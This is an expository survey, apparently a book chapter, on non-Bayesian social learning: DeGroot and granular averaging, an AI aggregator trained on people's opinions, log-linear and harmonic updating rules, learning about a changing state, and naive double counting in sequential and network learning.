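A person can also distort the consensus while trying to follow the rule. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) considers people who slightly misperceive what their neighbours think. If everyone hears opinions as 0.01 higher than they are, all opinions rise by 0.01 per round indefinitely.

A single person who consistently mishears others can stop averaging from working. Under exact averaging, the influence-weighted average of opinions, sp(t), stays constant. If person i listens only to others and always hears their opinions as too high by b, this average rises by sᵢb every round. In a large balanced society sᵢ may be only one in a million, but with b = 0.1 the whole society's opinion will rise by 1 after ten million rounds. People receive signals only at the start, so no later evidence corrects the drift.

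Amir and colleagues' remedy is a granular rule, under which people round opinions to the nearest multiple of 1/m, for instance to the nearest hundredth. Each person first rounds the opinions she hears from her neighbours, which removes any misperception smaller than 1/(2m). She then averages them and rounds the result, resolving ties in favour of her current opinion.

Their earlier draft, *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (2021), uses a variant that makes the mechanism easier to see. If a person's opinion is already within ε of her neighbours' average, she keeps it. Otherwise she moves only as far as she must to be within ε. (For technical reasons, the opinion she keeps or moves is the one she held two rounds earlier.)

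Suppose people in a long line have all learned the true value of 0.5 when someone at the left end starts insisting on 0. Under exact averaging, everyone would eventually move to 0. With ε = 0.05, opinions settle as follows:

| | Stubborn person | 1st neighbour | 2nd | 3rd | 4th and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third neighbour hears an average of about 0.47, which is close enough to 0.5 that she keeps her opinion, so nobody beyond her is affected. With ε = 0.01, six people change their opinions, and with ε = 0.001, 21 do. A smaller ε lets false opinions spread further, but a larger one makes people stop averaging before they have pooled their signals well. The choice of m involves the same trade-off.

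Amir and colleagues prove that some compromise value of m always works if people have a limited number of neighbours and the number of people within r steps of anyone doesn't grow too fast with r. For any desired accuracy and probability, there is an m for which all but a limited number of people end up that close to the truth with at least that probability. This holds even if a limited number of people are as disruptive as they can be within a fixed range of opinions.

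The proof uses a measure of the squared disagreement between neighbours. Whenever someone changes her opinion, this measure falls by at least a fixed multiple of the change, so opinions can move only a limited distance in total. In the early rounds, the granular rule stays close to exact averaging, which brings opinions near the truth and removes most local disagreement. After that, too little disagreement remains for opinions to move much further.

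The growth condition is a serious restriction because it excludes trees and small-world networks, where a few steps can lead to most of the population. In the Indian villages that Banerjee and colleagues studied, households are on average 2.8 steps apart, so confining a stubborn person's influence to three steps would protect few people.

### An AI system that learns from the people it informs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI system that trains on people's opinions and reports an average back to them. Its training data in period t amount to

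m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t),

where the training weights αᵢ add up to one. Its output a(t) and people's opinions then change according to

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t),

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (average of the opinions i hears) + βᵢa(t).

Here βᵢ is person i's reliance on the system, and a low ρ means the system updates quickly. The system's first output, a(1) = m(0), is the weighted average of the original signals, and people begin using it one round later.

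Mathematically, the system is one more participant in DeGroot averaging, which gives its own last output a weight of ρ. Everyone still reaches a consensus. If everyone relies on it equally (βᵢ = β), the system's first output makes up a share

β / (β + 1 − ρ)

of that consensus. The rest comes from the signals after they have passed through the network. A slow system therefore preserves an average that it took before people influenced one another, while a fast one mostly repeats what they have since come to believe.

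Suppose that a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and that people are five times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's signals should have two thirds of the influence, but without the AI system they have 76 percent. The table shows their influence when the training weights match the groups' sizes:

| Reliance on the AI system | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
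|---|---|---|
| Both groups 20% | 72% | 67% |
| Majority 5%, minority 90% | 80% | 68% |

If both groups rely on AI equally, even the fast system helps. But if mainly the minority uses it, the fast system makes the imbalance worse than it was without AI, because people in the minority replace their own group's views with an output that mostly reflects the majority's, while people in the majority hardly listen to anyone outside their own group. The slow system does well in both cases.

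Whoever chooses the training weights may not know how segregated the society is or who relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask which weights reduce the error for every level of reliance and a wide range of segregation. They prove that essentially no weights do this (the set has measure zero) when ρ is below a threshold ρ* between 0 and 1, but a range of weights does when ρ is above it. The threshold depends on the groups' relative sizes and the range of segregation.

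Slow updating has this advantage only because the system starts well. If it were first trained on opinions that people had already discussed, slow updating would preserve the distortions in those opinions. In the model, the true state also stays fixed, so slow updating can't leave the system out of date.

Favouring the minority in training isn't a reliable correction either. When both groups have the same low reliance on the system and the minority gets more than half of the training weight, the system improves learning only at intermediate levels of segregation. With little segregation it overcorrects, and with a lot of segregation the groups interact too little to limit its bias. Giving the majority too much weight is always harmful. In the example where the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80 percent of the training weight makes learning worse than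 having no AI system.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones. Each group has signals about only one of two topics. Each local system trains on the opinions of the group that knows about its topic, and that group relies on the system more than the other group does. The global system uses the same training weights for both topics.

People without signals about a topic start with an opinion of 0 on it, and the informed group's average signal is normalised to 1. Suppose the first group has a share w of the influence under the global system. Opinions settle at w on the first topic, which is too low by 1 − w, and at 1 − w on the second, which is too low by w. The errors add up to one whatever w is. The same is true without any AI system, because the network's influence weights are the same for both topics. Local systems reduce both errors, so theirs add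 up to less than one. Replacing them with a global system must therefore make learning worse on at least one topic.

In the two-group example, the errors without AI are 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. With ρ = 0.5, these errors fall to 0.10 and 0.39 if each group gives a weight of 40 percent to the system for its own topic and 10 percent to the other system.

The argument assumes that the global AI system uses the same training weights for every topic, so it doesn't apply to a system that learns whose opinions to trust on each one. It also assumes that uninformed people's zeros count as opinions. If people ignored neighbours who knew nothing, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, and the AI system did the same, these errors would disappear, because every opinion on a topic would come from someone with a signal about it.

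## Which simple rules succeed when new evidence keeps arriving?

In the models so far, people who average start with at most one signal each and then only exchange opinions, so no new evidence can correct an error that the network has magnified. But farmers who share opinions about a seed also see a new harvest every year. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, add a steady stream of private signals to the DeGroot rule. They find that people then learn the truth in any strongly connected network, however unequal their influence.

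### Averaging with a stream of signals

In this model, there is a finite list of possible states, and each person assigns a probability to each of them. Every period, she updates on a new private signal by Bayes' rule and then averages the result with her neighbours' beliefs from the period before:

new belief of i = aᵢᵢ × (i's belief after Bayes' rule) + Σ (over neighbours j) aᵢⱼ × (j's previous belief).

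The weights are fixed and add up to one. For example, suppose Ruth and Sam both start at 50 percent for A, and Ruth sees a signal for A that is right two times in three. Bayes' rule raises her belief to 67 percent. If she then gives equal weight to that 67 percent and Sam's 50 percent, she ends the period at 58 percent.

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that everyone becomes certain of the true state, with probability one, under four conditions:

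- The network is strongly connected.
- Everyone gives some weight to her own updated belief.
- At least one person initially considers the true state possible.
- For every false state, at least one person's signals help to distinguish it from the true one.

These conditions can hold even when nobody could learn the truth alone. In one of their examples, seven people form a ring, and each listens only to the next. One of eight possible states is true. Each person can use her own signals to rule out a different false state, but not to distinguish among the other seven. Alone, she would never learn which of those seven is true. Because each also listens to her neighbour, they all eventually learn the truth.

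The proof uses an average of everyone's belief in the true state, weighted by each person's influence under the DeGroot rule. Listening to neighbours leaves this average unchanged, while new signals raise it in expectation. Since the average can't exceed one, these gains must eventually shrink to zero, which happens only once everyone correctly predicts her own future signals. To predict long runs of signals correctly, a person must have ruled out every state in which her signals would follow a different pattern. Her belief in a state always includes a share of her neighbours' beliefs in it, so she can rule it out only if everyone she listens to, directly or indirectly, does too.

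Unequal influence no longer prevents learning, because nobody contributes only a single signal. In a large star, the hub's one signal made up a third of the consensus, and its error never went away. If the hub gets a new signal every period, her errors cancel out over time, as everyone else's do. Even if the most influential people have completely uninformative signals, they still pass on what they hear from others.

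People without useful signals do have to listen to others, however. Suppose Sam's signals reveal the true state with certainty every period, but he gives 10 percent of his weight to Tess, who has no useful signals, listens to nobody and puts 50 percent probability on the false state. Sam then always puts 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent probability on the false state. If Tess gave Sam any weight, both would become certain of the truth.

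Jadbabaie and colleagues show that Bayesian agents also learn the truth in strongly connected networks under similar conditions. But a Bayesian agent who initially rules out the true state can never come to believe in it, whereas a naive agent can, because averaging can spread a possibility that only one person took seriously at first. The theorem doesn't cover speed, though, and one kind of agent may learn much faster than the other.

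### Which assumptions lead to which rule

Some economists consider the weighted average an arbitrary choice. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, therefore start from assumptions about how people treat their neighbours' beliefs and work out which rules satisfy those assumptions. In their model, people still apply Bayes' rule to their own signals.

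The main assumption is imperfect recall, which means that a person treats her neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of all they have revealed. If her neighbour Sam is 80 percent confident in a state today, she ignores whether he was at 80 or 50 percent yesterday, although only the rise from 50 would show her that he has just seen new evidence. Label neutrality means that she treats all states alike, so renaming them changes nothing. Monotonicity means that she becomes more confident in a state when a neighbour does.

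The last assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives. How likely she considers A relative to B depends only on how likely her neighbours consider A relative to B, and not on their views about C. Averaging violates this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Sam | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If Tess adopts the average and then learns that C is false, she puts 0.13/0.50 = 26 percent on A. If everyone learns that C is false before Tess takes the average, Ruth moves to 80 percent on A and Sam to 20 percent, so Tess puts 50 percent on A. The order matters because Ruth mostly believed in C, so in the first case she adds little to the average's weights on A and B.

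If there are at least three states, the four assumptions together leave only one kind of rule, log-linear updating:

new log-odds = Σ aⱼ × (j's log-odds), with all aⱼ > 0,

where the sum includes the person's own belief. By the independence assumption, her new log-odds of A against B must be some function g of her neighbours' log-odds of A against B. By label neutrality, g is the same for every pair of states. The log-odds of A against C are those of A against B plus those of B against C, so g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear. Monotonicity makes the weights positive.

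Molavi and colleagues also replace independence with separability, which means that a person's belief in A depends only on her neighbours' beliefs in A. Since probabilities must add up to one, a similar argument shows that her belief must be a weighted sum of theirs, possibly plus a constant. If the weights add up to one, the constant is zero and this is the DeGroot rule.

In some networks, including those without loops of three or more people, Bayesian agents satisfy every assumption for log-linear updating except imperfect recall. If Ruth and Sam observe each other, for example, each adds the other's log-odds to their own and subtracts the evidence both have already counted. This subtraction requires negative weights on earlier reports, as in anti-imitation, so agents must remember those reports.

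### Two beliefs, three answers

Suppose there are only two states, and Ruth gives A a probability of 0.9 while Sam gives it 0.5. Averaging these probabilities with equal weights gives 0.7. The log-linear rule combines log-odds instead. Ruth's odds are 9 to 1 and Sam's are 1 to 1, so equal weights that sum to one give odds of √(9 × 1) = 3, or a probability of 0.75. Adding the log-odds with a weight of one on each gives odds of 9, or a probability of 0.9.

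If Ruth and Sam have independent evidence, 0.9 is correct. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin study people who add log-odds in full because they treat their sources as independent. But if both start at 0.9 because they read the same newspaper, adding in full gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 99 percent, while the other two rules correctly leave them at 0.9.

Rules that keep a belief everyone already shares are called unanimous. For log-linear and DeGroot updating, this means that the weights sum to one. It may seem too cautious, because agreement between independent sources should make people more confident. When people talk every period, however, most of what they hear is information they have already counted. Here is what happens if Ruth and Sam hear each other every period, use log-linear updating with equal weights, and each keep receiving independent signals that are right two times in three:

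| Weight on each belief | Sum of weights | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | Neither is ever more than 80 percent sure |
| 1/2 | 1 | Both become certain of the truth |
| 1 | 2 | Both become certain of a false state with probability 20 percent |

If two agents give each other's log-odds and their own a weight of one, the sum of their log-odds doubles each period before they add new signals. Once both get signals for the same state in the same period, later signals can never reverse the sign of this sum. Both signals are right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9, so the first matching pair is wrong one time in five. If the weights are 1/4 instead, the sum halves each period before they add new signals, so old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives.

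Molavi and colleagues prove this for a broad class of rules, in which

(new belief in A) / (new belief in B) = ψ(neighbours' beliefs in A) / ψ(neighbours' beliefs in B).

In the DeGroot rule, ψ is a weighted sum of beliefs, and in log-linear updating it is a product of beliefs, each raised to the power of its weight. ψ is homogeneous of degree d if doubling all the beliefs multiplies it by 2ᵈ. The rule is unanimous exactly when d = 1. Everyone may mislearn if d is above one, and everyone remains uncertain forever if it is below one.

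### Leaning towards the confident or the doubtful

Unanimity alone doesn't guarantee learning. It also matters whose beliefs count most when neighbours disagree. Molavi and colleagues measure this by logarithmic curvature, which is constant for rules of the form

ψ = (a₁x₁^κ + … + aₙxₙ^κ)^(1/κ),

where xⱼ is neighbour j's belief in a state and κ is the curvature. The DeGroot rule has κ = 1, and log-linear updating is the limit as κ approaches 0. The harmonic rule, which takes a harmonic mean of beliefs in each state and then rescales them to add up to one, has κ = −1. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, give a plain interpretation: with positive curvature, people lean towards the neighbours who are most convinced of a state, and with negative curvature towards those who most doubt it.

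All unanimous rules in this class lead to the truth if their curvature stays between −1 and 1. Outside that range, learning fails for some networks and signals. To see why, suppose ten people hear one another and give everyone equal weight, but only one of them gets informative signals, which are right two times in three. A is true. The last two columns show how much the log-odds of A change per period on average, once everyone is almost certain of A or of B:

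| Curvature | Rule | Belief from 0.9 and 0.5 | Change if almost certain of A | Change if almost certain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 0.67 | −0.018 | +0.074 |
| 1 | DeGroot | 0.70 | +0.002 | +0.046 |
| 0 | Log-linear | 0.75 | +0.023 | +0.023 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.79 | +0.046 | +0.002 |
| −2 | | 0.82 | +0.074 | −0.018 |

With a curvature of 2, people drift away from the truth whenever they get close to it, so they never become certain. With −2, they can become certain of B and stay that way. With curvatures from −1 to 1, they always drift towards the truth.

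The DeGroot rule only just works. Suppose everyone puts a tiny probability e on B. A new signal multiplies the informed person's e by L, the likelihood ratio of B against A, and averaging then gives everyone e × (0.9 + 0.1L). L averages one when A is true. The average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, so log(0.9 + 0.1L) is slightly negative on average, and e gradually shrinks to zero. With a curvature of 2, L² replaces L and averages 1.5, which is enough to make e grow in this example. In a group of two with one informed person, beliefs would still drift slowly towards the truth under the same rule, so a curvature outside the range doesn't always cause failure.

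### How fast people learn

For log-linear updating with weights that sum to one, Molavi and colleagues also give a formula for speed. Listening to neighbours leaves the influence-weighted average of everyone's log-odds unchanged, so this average is the sum of all past signals, each multiplied by the influence weight sⱼ of the person who received it. The total grows without limit, and any single signal makes up a shrinking share of it. Everyone's belief in false states eventually falls roughly like e^(−γt), where

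γ = min over false states θ̂ of Σ sⱼhⱼ(θ̂), and

hⱼ(θ̂) = Σ (over signals) P(signal | truth) × log [P(signal | truth) / P(signal | θ̂)].

Here hⱼ(θ̂), the relative entropy, is the average evidence against θ̂ in one of person j's signals. For a signal that is right two times in three, it is (log 2)/3 ≈ 0.23. If people's weights change over time, their influence does too, and the formula uses its long-run average.

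The minimum appears because people have to rule out every false state, including the one hardest to distinguish from the truth. Suppose people in the ring of seven use log-linear updating and give equal weight to themselves and their neighbour. With the signals Jadbabaie and colleagues chose, the group takes about 16 periods to make the easiest false state to rule out 99 times less likely than the truth, but about 246 periods to do the same for the hardest.

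Influence now affects how fast the group learns instead of what it finally believes. In the star of ten people, the hub has influence 10/28 and each of the others has 2/28. If only the hub gets informative signals, and they are right two times in three, the group needs about 56 periods to reach odds of 99 to 1 on the truth. If only one of the others gets them, the group needs about 278. Bayesian agents would need about 20 in either case, plus a round or two for the evidence to spread, because they give each signal a weight of one wherever it comes from.

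If all ten people are equally well informed, they become confident no faster than one person alone would, because the influence weights add up to one and γ stays the same. Talking makes their beliefs less noisy, so they are wrong less often along the way, but they don't realise how much evidence they have. Bayesian agents who receive all the signals would become confident ten times as fast.

People may also listen less to others as they gain experience. Molavi and colleagues show that DeGroot and log-linear agents still learn if their attention to neighbours shrinks more slowly than 1/t, as 1/√t does. If it shrinks much faster, people with uninformative signals may never learn. For example, suppose everyone can hear everyone else, and attention shrinks like 1/t^α. An informed neighbour's log-odds grow in proportion to t, so an uninformed person gains roughly t × 1/t^α in period t. If α is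 above 2, these gains add up to a finite amount, so she never becomes sure.

### When people use different rules

These results mostly assume that people keep using the same rule. Oukaci and colleagues let each person have her own rule and switch rules on a schedule fixed in advance. They prove that everyone still learns the truth if all the rules are unanimous, their curvature stays between −1 and 1, and people don't stop listening too quickly. The proof also assumes that the network stays the same and that different people's signals are independent.

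Oukaci and colleagues also prove that the log-odds against a false state can't grow faster per period than the expected strength of the strongest signal anyone receives. The limit holds because a unanimous rule never produces log-odds more extreme than those it combines. They propose this limit as a benchmark for any form of social organisation, but Bayesian agents can exceed it. If ten people have signals that are right two times in three, the limit is below log 2 ≈ 0.69 per period, while Bayesian agents who pool all ten signals gain 2.3.

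Curvature can greatly affect how fast people learn. Suppose attention to neighbours fades to zero, but slowly enough for learning. If everyone's curvature is at least −1 and below some fixed negative number, everyone learns at least as fast as the best-informed person would alone. If everyone's curvature is above some fixed positive number and at most 1, nobody learns faster than the worst-informed person would alone, apart from what little she picks up from others. With averaging, someone who gives a neighbour 10 percent of her weight must put at least a tenth of that neighbour's probability on a false state, so one uninformed person slows everyone's learning. The harmonic rule pulls beliefs towards those of whoever doubts a false state most, who usually has evidence against it.

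In a simulation by Oukaci and colleagues, a committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers assesses a viable project. The engineers' signals reveal only technical problems and the economists' only cost problems, while the managers have weak evidence about both. Under log-linear updating, the log-odds against either problem should grow by about 0.12 per period in the long run. If everyone switches to the harmonic rule, this rate is theoretically guaranteed to be at least 0.34, the rate of a single expert. Bayesian agents who pool all the signals would achieve 0.72. In the simulations, committees that switched in period 10 lost their doubts faster than those that didn't, even though they received no more evidence.

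However, people using the harmonic rule would defer just as much to someone who wrongly doubts the truth, and Oukaci and colleagues acknowledge that a misinformed or manipulative person could exploit this. Their theorems assume that everyone interprets her own signals correctly.

### When the state itself changes

With a fixed state, old evidence remains valid, so counting it repeatedly may only slow people down. If the state changes, old evidence becomes misleading. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, study people who track a moving state, and compare those who combine estimates with fixed weights with those who calculate the most accurate weights. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, ask when a large group can keep up with such a state. In their model, the state is a number that follows

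θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + νₜ, with 0 < |ρ| ≤ 1,

where νₜ is a random change with variance 1. Each person sees a noisy private signal of the current state and the recent estimates of people in her neighbourhood, makes one estimate, and is then replaced by a successor. In the equilibrium that Dasaratha and colleagues study, Bayesian agents use fixed weights, much as in the DeGroot rule, but some of these weights can be negative.

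Suppose a source knows the going wage exactly. Many newspapers learn the previous period's wage from it and combine this with their own noisy signals of the current wage. A reader sees only the newspapers' estimates, one period later. Say the wage was 20 two periods ago and 24 one period ago. If every newspaper gave half the weight to its own signal, their errors would average out, and the average estimate would be 22. The reader can't tell whether the wage rose from 20 to 24 or stayed at 22, however many newspapers she reads.

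Now suppose half the newspapers have better signals and give them a weight of 3/4. Their average estimate is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 20 = 23, while the others' is still 22. A Bayesian reader has two equations for two unknown wages, and can calculate

2 × 23 − 22 = 24.

She subtracts the estimates that rely more on old information and so recovers the latest wage she could learn. A naive reader who takes any average of the two groups gets a number between 22 and 23.

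The two groups have to differ enough. If their weights on their own signals were 0.51 and 0.50, the reader would have to multiply the group averages by 50 and −49, which would also magnify any remaining noise. She doesn't need to know the whole network to find the right weights. Dasaratha and colleagues point out that she needs only the variances and covariances of her neighbours' errors, which she could estimate from past data with something close to a linear regression.

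They prove that this works in large random networks if everyone's neighbours include many people with signals of at least two different qualities. There is then an equilibrium in which the variance of each person's error about the previous state is at most C/n, where n is the population size and C is a constant. This is about as fast as the variance could shrink as the population grows.

If everyone's signals are equally good, even Bayesian agents can do badly. Suppose everyone hears everyone else, ρ is 1, and people give their own signals a weight of 10 percent. The error variance of their estimates is at least 0.9²/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.3, however large the group. If they knew the previous state exactly, the error variance would be at most 1. Differences in network position can't fully replace differences in signal quality. Making one person's signal much worse can help everyone, including her,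 because her estimate then reflects mostly old information, which the others can subtract from what they hear.

Naive agents can't benefit from such differences because they take each neighbour's estimate at face value and so never give anyone a negative weight. In a simulation by Dasaratha and colleagues with 600 people in two groups, naive agents make larger errors than Bayesian agents whether or not the groups' signals differ in quality. More generally, if nobody uses negative weights and everyone gives at least some minimum weight to other people's estimates, errors about the previous state don't vanish in any network, however large. Every estimate then contains some outdated information, which averaging can't remove.

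Naive agents would all do better in the long run if they gave slightly more weight to their own signals. Each overrates what she hears from others, so she would gain directly. The change would also make agents' estimates less alike, and so more useful to those who hear them later.

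## What goes wrong when people treat each observed action as independent evidence?

In the example of Ruth, Sam and Tess, a naive Tess counted Ruth's signal twice, and a naive fourth speaker would have counted it four times. Eyster and Rabin (2010) work out what happens when the line of speakers never ends. The state is equally likely to be A or B. Each person has one independent signal, sees what everyone before her chose, and then chooses a number that reveals exactly how likely she thinks A is.

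Signals are unbounded and choices reveal beliefs, so people never stop revealing what they know, which should make learning easy. Bayesian agents only have to add their own signal to the belief of the person just before them, and they become certain of the truth as the queue grows. A naive agent treats every earlier belief as if it came from that person's signal alone.

### How the count doubles

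Let λₜ be the log-odds that person t's signal justifies, and aₜ the log-odds that her choice reveals. A naive agent adds up everything she sees:

aₜ = λₜ + Pₜ, where Pₜ = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ₋₁.

The next person sees one more choice, so what she takes from others is

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + aₜ = 2Pₜ + λₜ.

Each step therefore doubles the weight on every signal already in the total and adds the newest signal once:

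- P₂ = λ₁
- P₃ = 2λ₁ + λ₂
- P₄ = 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ + λ₃

For k of at least 2, person k counts the first signal 2^(k−2) times. (Eyster and Rabin give 2^(k−1) in their introduction, but their later general formula agrees with the steps above.) The tenth person counts the first signal 256 times and her own signal once. The first signal always gets half of the total weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

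Suppose A is true, but the first two signals favour B at odds of 2 to 1. All later signals favour A at the same odds.

| Person | Own signal, A to B | Bayesian belief | Naive belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 256 |
| 6 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 65,536 |

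The seventh naive person would need a signal favouring A by more than 8 billion to 1 to switch from B to A. If later signals kept favouring A at 2 to 1, people in the queue would still become more certain of B.

### The chance of a confident mistake

The probability of such an outcome is easy to calculate if signals are normally distributed, with mean +1 if A is true, mean −1 if B is true, and standard deviation σ. A signal s then justifies log-odds of 2s/σ², so log-odds are proportional to signals. Dividing the total by the weight on the first signal shows that the queue's final belief depends only on the sign of

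S = s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4 + s₄/8 + …

If S is positive, people become certain of A, and if it is negative, they become certain of B. When A is true, S is normal with mean 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and variance σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4σ²/3. The probability of becoming certain of B is therefore

P(S < 0) = Φ(−2/√(4σ²/3)) = Φ(−√3/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is about 4 percent for σ = 1 and 19 percent for σ = 2.

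Someone who correctly pools n signals favours the wrong state with probability Φ(−√n/σ). An endless naive queue is therefore exactly as accurate as three people who pool their signals. With σ = 2, one person alone would be wrong 31 percent of the time, so even naive agents become somewhat more accurate by watching others. But the hundredth Bayesian agent in the same queue would be wrong only about three times in ten million.

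Naive agents are also far too confident. With σ = 2, the tenth person's log-odds in favour of the truth average 256, when ten signals justify only 5. Naive agents in the same queue become certain of the false state almost one time in five, which never happens with Bayesian agents.

Unbounded signals don't prevent this, although they are enough for Bayesian agents to learn even from coarse choices. Once a naive queue favours B, the strength of the signal needed to reverse its belief roughly doubles with each person. Signals that strong become rare so quickly that, with positive probability, none ever arrives in time. Eyster and Rabin prove this for a broad class of signals, not just normally distributed ones.

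They also simulate a queue in which each person's signal s is the probability of A based on that signal alone. The signal has density 2s if A is true and 2(1 − s) if B is true. When A is true, the tenth naive person gives A a probability of 5 percent or less in 11 percent of runs, compared with 0.2 percent of runs for the tenth Bayesian.

Naive beliefs also move predictably. If the queue favours A, belief in A will tend to rise, because later people will count the same evidence again. Oddly, this means that a naive queue that stays moderately confident for a long time is probably wrong. Suppose many people in a row are between 90 and 99 percent sure of A. Each of them thinks she has seen a lot of independent evidence for A, so only a signal for B could have kept her below 99 percent. If nearly everyone received a signal for B, then B is more likely.

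### When watching others does harm

Whether naive agents would be better off alone depends on how heavily large mistakes are penalized. In the simulation, a person who chooses x loses (x − θ)², where θ is 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. Naive agents end up choosing 0 or 1 and are wrong about one time in nine, so they lose about 0.11 on average. A person who relied only on her own signal would lose more, 0.17.

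If the loss is instead (x − θ)⁴, moderate errors count less relative to large ones. Naive agents still lose 0.11, because they are completely wrong one time in nine. But someone who ignored all evidence and always chose 1/2 would lose only 1/16, or about 0.06. Observing others therefore makes naive agents worse off on average, which can't happen to Bayesian agents.

Even people who would certainly learn the truth alone can end up believing something false when they learn from each other. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and get a new signal at each turn. Each remembers her own past signals, so she adds to them only the other two people's latest beliefs. The weight on old signals grows by a factor of about 1.62 per turn instead of 2, but early signals still dominate. With positive probability, all three become certain of the false state.

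When people choose between only two restaurants, as in the standard cascade model, naive agents make the same choices as Bayesian ones. But they don't realise that the later choices carry no information, so they become certain that they have chosen the better restaurant. A newspaper review that could end a Bayesian herd would hardly affect a naive diner who had seen a hundred people choose the same place. Eyster and Rabin find that if people slightly dislike waiting, Bayesian diners learn which restaurant is better from others' willingness to queue, but naive diners may queue forever at the worse one.

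However, double counting requires at least two sources. If each person sees only the person just before her, a naive agent is wrong about where that person's belief came from, but she still counts every signal once and learns as well as a Bayesian agent. A naive agent also doesn't double count public information, since she knows everyone else has it too.

### Milder double counting

Few people would treat a hundred diners as a hundred independent opinions. In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin show that a much smaller error can have the same result. They define redundancy neglect by two numbers, N and c > 0. If the last N people all become more confident in a state by x on the log-odds scale, the next person becomes more confident by at least

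(1 + c)x.

For example, when N = 10 and c = 1, an agent treats ten predecessors as if they had two independent pieces of evidence in total. A fully naive agent has c = 9 when N = 10.

Eyster and Rabin prove that if everyone neglects redundancy in this sense and nobody anti-imitates, the population becomes certain of a false state with positive probability. They assume that private signals are unbounded and always affect choices, but only in limited proportion to their strength.

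Roughly, if ten people in a row have log-odds of at least z for B, the next ten will have at least (1 + c)z, apart from the effect of their own signals. Even with c = 0.1, the log-odds double about every 73 people. The evidence from new signals grows only in proportion to the number of people, so it can't offset this growth if the early lead is large enough.

People can still mislearn even if they give their own signals far too much weight or each predecessor too little. Someone who gives each of ten predecessors a fifth of the weight they seem to deserve still gives them a total weight of two. The proof requires everyone to neglect redundancy, though Eyster and Rabin suspect that it is enough if people do so on average.

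The general theorem establishes only that mislearning has a positive probability, which could be tiny. In Eyster and Rabin's medical example, the probability of settling on a bad treatment can approach one. The probability of mislearning depends on who sees whom and how much weight they give one another.

### Counting paths through a network

Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, calculate this probability for naive agents who see only some of their predecessors or trust some more than others. If Mᵢⱼ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that person i gives to an earlier person j, then

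aᵢ = λᵢ + Σ (over earlier people j) Mᵢⱼaⱼ.

A weight of one means that i treats j's belief as j's own signal, without discounting it. A smaller weight means that she thinks j's signal is less precise than it is, and a weight of zero can mean that she doesn't see j.

The number of times person n counts person i's signal is the number of paths of observation from n back to i. If everyone sees all predecessors, for instance, there are four paths from the fourth person to the first: directly, through the second person, through the third, and through the third and then the second. This is why she counts the first signal four times. If some weights are below one, a path counts as the product of the weights along it. In matrix form, the vector of beliefs is

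a = (I − M)⁻¹λ.

Dasaratha and He define person i's influence on person n as the share of all paths from n that end at i, counting n's own signal as one path. They prove that people become certain of the truth if and only if every person's influence on the nth person tends to zero as n grows. They assume that everyone late enough in the sequence is influenced, at least indirectly, by someone early.

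The condition resembles Golub and Jackson's for a wise society but is much harder to satisfy. Learning fails whenever, from some point on, the weights each person gives her predecessors add up to at least 1 + ε for some fixed ε > 0. When each weight is zero or one, learning fails if everyone sees at least two people. Learning can fail without people becoming certain of a false state. If everyone after the second person sees only the first two, for example, beliefs vary with each person's own signal and never settle.

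Suppose people give weight δ to the person just before them, δ² to the one before that, and so on. If δ is above 1/2, early signals have too much influence. If it is below 1/2, old information fades and people remain uncertain. They learn the truth only when δ is exactly 1/2, in which case the weights add up to nearly one for people late in the sequence.

With normal signals, the path counts also determine accuracy. If bᵢ is the number of times person n counts person i's signal, n favours the true state with probability Φ(√m/σ), where

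m = (b₁ + … + bₙ)² / (b₁² + … + bₙ²).

Her belief is then as accurate as one that correctly pools m signals, so the more evenly she counts the signals, the better.

### Why more links can make things worse

Suppose everyone gives the same weight q to each predecessor. Each new person then multiplies the weight on old signals by 1 + q instead of 2, and the long-run belief is worth 1 + 2/q signals:

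| Weight on each predecessor | Signals the final belief is worth | Chance of certainty in the false state (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 1% |

When people pay less attention to one another, more signals enter the total before the early ones dominate it. Dasaratha and He found the same pattern in simulations where people see each predecessor with probability q. People in their experiment also learned less from others in denser networks. By contrast, Bayesian agents with unbounded signals can learn the truth in both dense and sparse networks.

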